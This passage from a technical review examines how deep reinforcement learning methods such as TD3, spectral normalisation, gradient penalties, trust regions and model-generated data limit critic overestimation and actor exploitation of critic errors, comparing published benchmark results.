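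Soft DDPG earned more than DDPG on six of seven tasks with rewards rounded into discrete steps, although some of the gains were tiny (15 to 22 on Hopper). With ordinary rewards it earned less on five of the seven. The average return fell from 4,276 to 189 on HalfCheetah and from 2,496 to 438 on Humanoid, but rose from 1,704 to 3,742 on Ant. Na and Lee attribute the losses to bias from the averaging. They prove that the averaged values differ from the true ones by at most

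γLσ√m/(1 − γ),

where L is the steepest slope of the averaged value and m is the number of action components. For L = 1, σ = 0.2, γ = 0.99 and 12 joints, that allows an error of 69, so the bound can't show whether bias or noisy updates caused the losses.

### Capping or penalising the slope

Spectral normalisation limits how steep a network can be by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so no normalised layer can stretch its input. Bjorck and colleagues applied it to agents that learn from camera images, after finding that larger networks with modern designs often failed. In one such failure, the critic's loss on its own training data rose and the actor's gradients spiked, which points to instability rather than overfitting.

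Bjorck and colleagues tested spectral normalisation on a DDPG-based agent. On a walking task, the agent scored 6 with a large network, 740 with a large network that was normalised, and 477 with a small conventional network. On a hopping robot's standing task, the three scores were 3, 797 and 404. The largest network took 125 milliseconds per training step, against 98 for the smallest. These results show that normalisation can make large networks perform well, but not that it does so by making the critic more accurate, because the study normalised the actor as well as the critic and measured losses, gradients and returns, not overestimation.

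Lee and colleagues got the opposite result when they normalised the critic of an ordinary TD3 agent. They also tested a gradient penalty, which adds λ‖∇_a Q̂‖² to the critic's loss, and their own method, PAVE, which steadies the action gradient while keeping the critic's peaks curved.

| Critic | Return, LunarLander | Return, Walker2d | Jitter, LunarLander | Jitter, Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
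| Ordinary TD3 | 228 | 4,834 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Spectral normalisation | −970 | 14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 202 | 5,011 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| PAVE | 264 | 5,563 | 0.54 | 1.27 |

The collapse to −970 and 14 makes sense if the normalisation covered every layer. A critic with two hidden layers could then have a slope of at most about 1.2. LunarLander's actions have two components between −1 and 1, so the critic's scores for the best and worst actions in a state could differ by at most 3.4, while a crash subtracts 100 points. The measured critic was indeed nearly flat, with a largest mixed derivative of 0.1 instead of 990. Bjorck and colleagues left the first and last layers of each network unnormalised, so the critic can still produce values at the required scale.

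A gradient penalty is more selective. Suppose the data cover the actions evenly and the training target is fixed. Ignoring what happens at the edges of the range, the penalty multiplies a component of the critic that varies as sin(ωa) by

1/(1 + λω²).

With λ = 0.01, the fast sine error shrinks to a fifth of its size and the slow one only to 96 percent. With λ = 1, the slow error also shrinks to a fifth. The same factors apply to the true value, so a strong penalty also shrinks real differences between actions.

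Lee and colleagues' results fit that pattern when the penalty is strong. On Walker2d, the return was about 5,000 for λ = 0.01 and 0.1, but 4,142 for λ = 1 and 484 for λ = 10. The weak penalties did little better than no penalty. On LunarLander, every setting they report had a lower return and more jitter than the ordinary agent.

PAVE did better than either method but took up to 1.4 times as long to converge. Its returns did not always rise with its smoothness, however. In a separate set of runs on Walker2d, a version with two of the three penalties earned the highest return (5,537, against 4,589 for the ordinary agent), though its actions were slightly more jittery than the ordinary agent's.

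### Lowering the critic's scores

Clipped double Q-learning, the full name for TD3's use of the lower of two scores, trains both critics towards

y = r + γ min(Q̂₁(s', π(s')), Q̂₂(s', π(s'))).

The target uses the lower of the two critics' scores, so if the first critic overrates an action and the second does not, the second critic's score is used. Taking the minimum also favours states where the critics' scores are less noisy, because the lower of two very noisy scores tends to be far too low.

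This method has the best direct evidence among the classic remedies because it greatly reduced overestimation in the comparisons with measured returns described earlier. Removing it from TD3 also cut the return on Ant by 80 percent.

It does not need to smooth anything. Take again the pair of critics with opposite errors, −a² + 0.1 sin(20a) and −a² − 0.1 sin(20a). The lower score is

−a² − 0.1|sin(20a)|,

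which never exceeds the true value and is highest at the best action, a = 0. But it has a sharp crest wherever the two critics cross, about every 0.16 along the range. An actor that starts at 0.8 and follows this score's slope stops at the crest at 0.785. Both critics are exactly right there, so the overestimate is zero, yet the true value is −0.62. With the first critic alone, the actor had stopped at −0.45. Pessimism can remove overestimation completely and still leave the actor stuck on false slopes.

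The usual objection to pessimism is that it replaces one bias with another. By the same arithmetic as maximisation bias, the lower of two scores with independent errors of standard deviation 1 is 0.56 too low on average, and bootstrapping could turn that into an underestimate of about 56. The actor's preference for overrated actions raises the estimates, but there's no reason to expect the two effects to cancel exactly. Using the lower of two critics' scores in a retuned DDPG agent raised its return on Ant from 564 to 3,819 but lowered it on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470.

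Larger ensembles give finer control over how much to lower the scores. A common rule scores an action by the critics' average minus ρ times the standard deviation of their scores, so the deduction grows with their disagreement. With ten independent critics and ρ = 0.5, the result is about 0.5 too low, similar to the lower of two scores, but it varies much less (a standard deviation of 0.34 instead of 0.83). *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used ten critics with a pessimism coefficient of 0.5 on most tasks, but set the coefficient to zero for a humanoid in a maze.

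Disagreement among the critics reveals only errors they do not share. If all ten overrate an action by 20 points, the deduction is zero. The best-of-N robot experiment used the same deduction, and success still collapsed. Each extra critic also adds computation to every update.

Pessimism can also suppress exploration. Suppose a new action is truly worth 60 and a familiar one is worth 55. Both critics score the familiar action at 55, but they score the new one at 70 and 45. The new action has the higher average score, 57.5, but an agent that uses the lower of the two scores will prefer the familiar action and may never collect the experience that would correct the 45. Voelcker and colleagues cite earlier findings that strong pessimism suits learning from a fixed dataset but is very harmful when an agent has to explore, though they still kept two critics in their own agent.

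### Holding the actor back

TD3 updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critic can reduce its error before the next actor update. An experiment on Hopper shows why this might help. Fujimoto and colleagues varied how quickly the target critic followed the learned critic. With a fixed policy, the value estimates settled at similar levels at every speed, although they fluctuated more without a slow-moving target critic. When the actor was learning from the critic, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge.

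The critic was therefore stable without slowly updated targets until the policy began learning from it. This supports the feedback account, although a changing policy also changes which actions the critic must evaluate. Removing the delay in actor updates lowered returns by 27 percent on Hopper but raised them slightly on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

Other methods restrict where the actor can go. A trust region sets a limit on how far the policy may move from a reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm reduces the critic's influence on the next updates, and if the policy stays well within it, the algorithm increases that influence. The critic can stay as rough as before. The amplification lemma discussed earlier gives a reason for such a limit, since it bounds how far critic errors can move a policy when the critic's influence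 is weak.

Dong and colleagues used trust regions to fine-tune flow policies, which generate an action by transforming random noise in many small steps. They tested the method on ten groups of simulated tasks from the OGBench benchmark. In most groups, loosening the trust region's limit left success unchanged or reduced it, but one group of puzzles needed a loose limit. A tight limit protects the policy from critic errors but also prevents it from reaching improvements far from the data.

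The trust region was not enough on the tasks where a robot arm moves three or four cubes. Dong and colleagues kept it in place there and compared four additions to the critic's training:

- A value penalty adds c[Q̂(s,π(s)) − Q̂(s,a_data)] to the loss, where a_data is the stored action. It lowers the score of the policy's own action relative to the stored one.
- A gradient penalty adds the squared slope at the policy's own action.
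- A distance penalty, taken from the offline algorithm ReBRAC, subtracts β‖a' − a'_data‖² from the next action's score in the target, where a' is the policy's action and a'_data the stored one.
- An in-sample critic computes its targets only from stored actions. It estimates each state's value from the better stored actions there, so no untried action enters a target.

The value penalty worked best on both sets of tasks. The gradient penalty also helped, most clearly with four cubes. The distance penalty and the in-sample critic made little difference.

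The in-sample critic fails even though its bootstrap targets never use untried actions. The actor still follows the critic's gradient at π(s), where nothing in the training corrects the critic. Excluding untried actions from the targets therefore does not stop the actor from exploiting the critic's errors on actions the data doesn't cover.

Does the value penalty work by smoothing? For actions close together,

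Q̂(s,π(s)) − Q̂(s,a_data) ≈ ∇_a Q̂(s,π(s)) · (π(s) − a_data),

so reducing the gap flattens the critic along the line between the two actions. If the slope along that line is 4 and the actions are 0.5 apart, the gap is 2. Halving the gap halves the average slope. The penalty says nothing about slopes in other directions, and a bump between the two actions can survive because only the scores at the ends count.

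The penalty also pushes down high scores whether or not they are deserved. If the network can fit the stored and chosen actions separately, the stored action's score settles c/2 above its target under the squared loss, but nothing in the loss stops the chosen action's score from falling. In practice, the network tends to give similar actions similar scores, which limits the fall.

Dong and colleagues' full method, which combines the value penalty with a policy update that needs less computation, succeeded in 75 percent of attempts across 50 tasks. The strongest competing method, the algorithm from *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, succeeded in 68 percent. With four cubes, the figures were 54 and 19 percent. The competing algorithm did better on the larger puzzle (99 against 85 percent) and with two cubes (81 against 58 percent), where Dong and colleagues had switched the penalty off because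 a strong one lowered performance.

On a real two-armed robot, a large pretrained policy flipped a plastic bag in 15 of 30 attempts before fine-tuning, 20 after offline training, and 25 after further training on the robot. The robot experiment had no comparison run without the value penalty, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

The size of that effect depends on the policy update. The update that needs less compute uses the critic's slope at the final action directly, while the other passes that slope back through every step of the policy. The value penalty helped the second update much less. TD3 and SAC also use the slope directly, which suggests that they could benefit, but the penalty would also apply to the new actions an agent tries while exploring. The experiments report success rates and don't compare the critic's scores with measured returns, so they don't show whether the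 penalty made the critic more accurate or only more conservative.

### Evidence at the chosen actions

Voelcker and colleagues' method, MAD-TD, trains the critic on the pairs that the replay buffer lacks. It learns a model that predicts the reward and next state for any action. In each training batch, it replaces 5 percent of the stored transitions, about 26 out of 512, with predictions for the current policy's action in the same state:

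(s, a, r, s') becomes (s, π(s), r̂, ŝ').

In the walking example, the model would predict the reward and next state if the robot pushed off from the crouch, and the critic would train on that prediction. The training target still includes the critic's own estimate at the predicted state ŝ', so an error there can still spread. But the score for pushing off is now trained on a predicted outcome, rather than depending only on how the network generalises.

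The theory does not imply that 5 percent is enough, and it would have been too little to stop the divergence in the linear version of the walking example. The evidence that such a small share works with neural critics comes from experiments.

Most of the return experiments used 8 updates per environment step. With model data, returns on the dog tasks improved or held steady as the number of updates per step rose, instead of stagnating or falling as they did without it. Voelcker and colleagues turned off one-step planning during acting, the agent's other use of the model, so the improvement came from the critic's training. But extra updates raised returns only slightly on most tasks, with dog run the main exception.

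The complete agent, with planning, matched or beat two strong competitors on most of the dog and humanoid tasks. On a wider set of tasks, periodic network resets could still help the agent when it did not plan, so model data did not solve every problem that resets address. The agent also did worse than one competitor on some simple tasks, and learned slowly when rewards were rare.

The most direct evidence that model data corrects the critic comes from a ratio of 1, where it closed the gap between the critic's loss on the current policy's actions and its loss on held-out stored actions. The strong overestimation early in training also disappeared on all the dog and humanoid tasks, so the critic's score and its target probably did not share an error that the loss would miss.

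Voelcker and colleagues then tested whether any kind of extra data would work. At a ratio of 8, they kept the 5 percent share but had the model predict the results of uniformly random actions. Returns dropped almost to the level of the agent without model data. They also tried SynthER, an earlier method that generates transitions resembling those in the buffer. It learned almost nothing on most of the hard tasks, and its critic's values diverged wherever it failed.

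These controls rule out the quantity of data as the explanation, but they are weaker evidence on whether the data must match the policy's exact action. In a body with many joints, a uniformly random action is almost never close to the policy's, and the model was probably trained on few actions like it, so its predictions for it may be poor. Adding increasing amounts of noise to the policy's action would show how close the synthetic actions have to be.

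### Can the actor exploit the model instead?

Voelcker and colleagues' argument for the model depends on its errors being independent of the actor's search, but those errors still reach the actor through the critic. Suppose a faulty prediction inflates the target by m(s,a). Where synthetic data dominate, training moves the critic's error towards m, and the actor then follows the slope of m along with the critic's other slopes.

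The model's training also depends on the critic, because part of the model's loss compares the critic's output at the predicted next state with its output at the real one. If the critic gives two different states the same score, this part of the loss does not penalise the model for confusing them.

Voelcker and colleagues found that increasing the share of model-generated data beyond 5 percent brought little further gain, and that large shares reduced returns. They concluded that the agent had learned to exploit the model. The decline could also have come from having fewer real transitions in each batch, or from inaccurate predictions that the actor was not exploiting. Comparing predicted and real rewards at the policy's actions would help separate these causes. Exploitation should make the predictions more optimistic as the share grows, and more optimistic at the policy's actions than at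 random ones nearby.

A weaker form of the argument still holds. The model learns from observed rewards and next states, so its errors do not feed back into its targets as the critic's do. When the robot tries an action that the model overrates, the result corrects the model directly. The model gets no such correction at states the robot no longer visits, such as the crouch, where an accurate model would help the critic most.

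Keeping the share to 5 percent matters because the other 95 percent of the batch trains the critic on real outcomes at nearby actions. The model's quality matters too. Returns fell steadily as its network shrank, although a model with 64-unit layers was still somewhat better than none.

### Smoothing or correction?

The experiments on these remedies differ in what they measured, and that limits what they show about the mechanism.

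| Remedy | Effect on the critic's shape | Measured besides return or success |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy smoothing | Averages the next score; the actor's surface can stay rough | – |
| Gaussian-averaged actor update | The actor climbs an averaged critic | – |
| Spectral normalisation | Limits slopes, true and false | Losses, gradients, jitter |
| Gradient penalty | Reduces slopes, true and false | Jitter, derivatives |
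| Lower of two scores | Can add sharp crests | Scores against returns |
| Trust region | None required | – |
| Value penalty | Flattens the line from stored to chosen action | – |
| Model data at π(s) | Lower probe readings, as a side effect | Loss at chosen actions, scores against returns |

The two remedies with measured reductions in overestimation are taking the lower of two value estimates and training the critic on model-generated data. Neither requires a smoother critic. Taking the lower estimate avoids many overestimates by discarding the higher one. Model-generated data gives the critic a target to fit at the actor's chosen action, which would correct its estimate even if the true value changed steeply there.

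Smoothing alone has a weaker record. It helped where the reward came in steps or a large network was unstable, but it destroyed learning when it removed the differences between good and bad actions. Model data lowered the probe readings on the humanoid tasks, so smoothing may have contributed to the success of model data. Training an agent without model data, but with a gradient penalty just strong enough to match those readings, would test this. If smoothness explains the benefit, this agent should overestimate by about as much as the agent trained with model data and earn similar returns. If it still overestimates, the benefit came from correcting the critic at the actions the actor chose.
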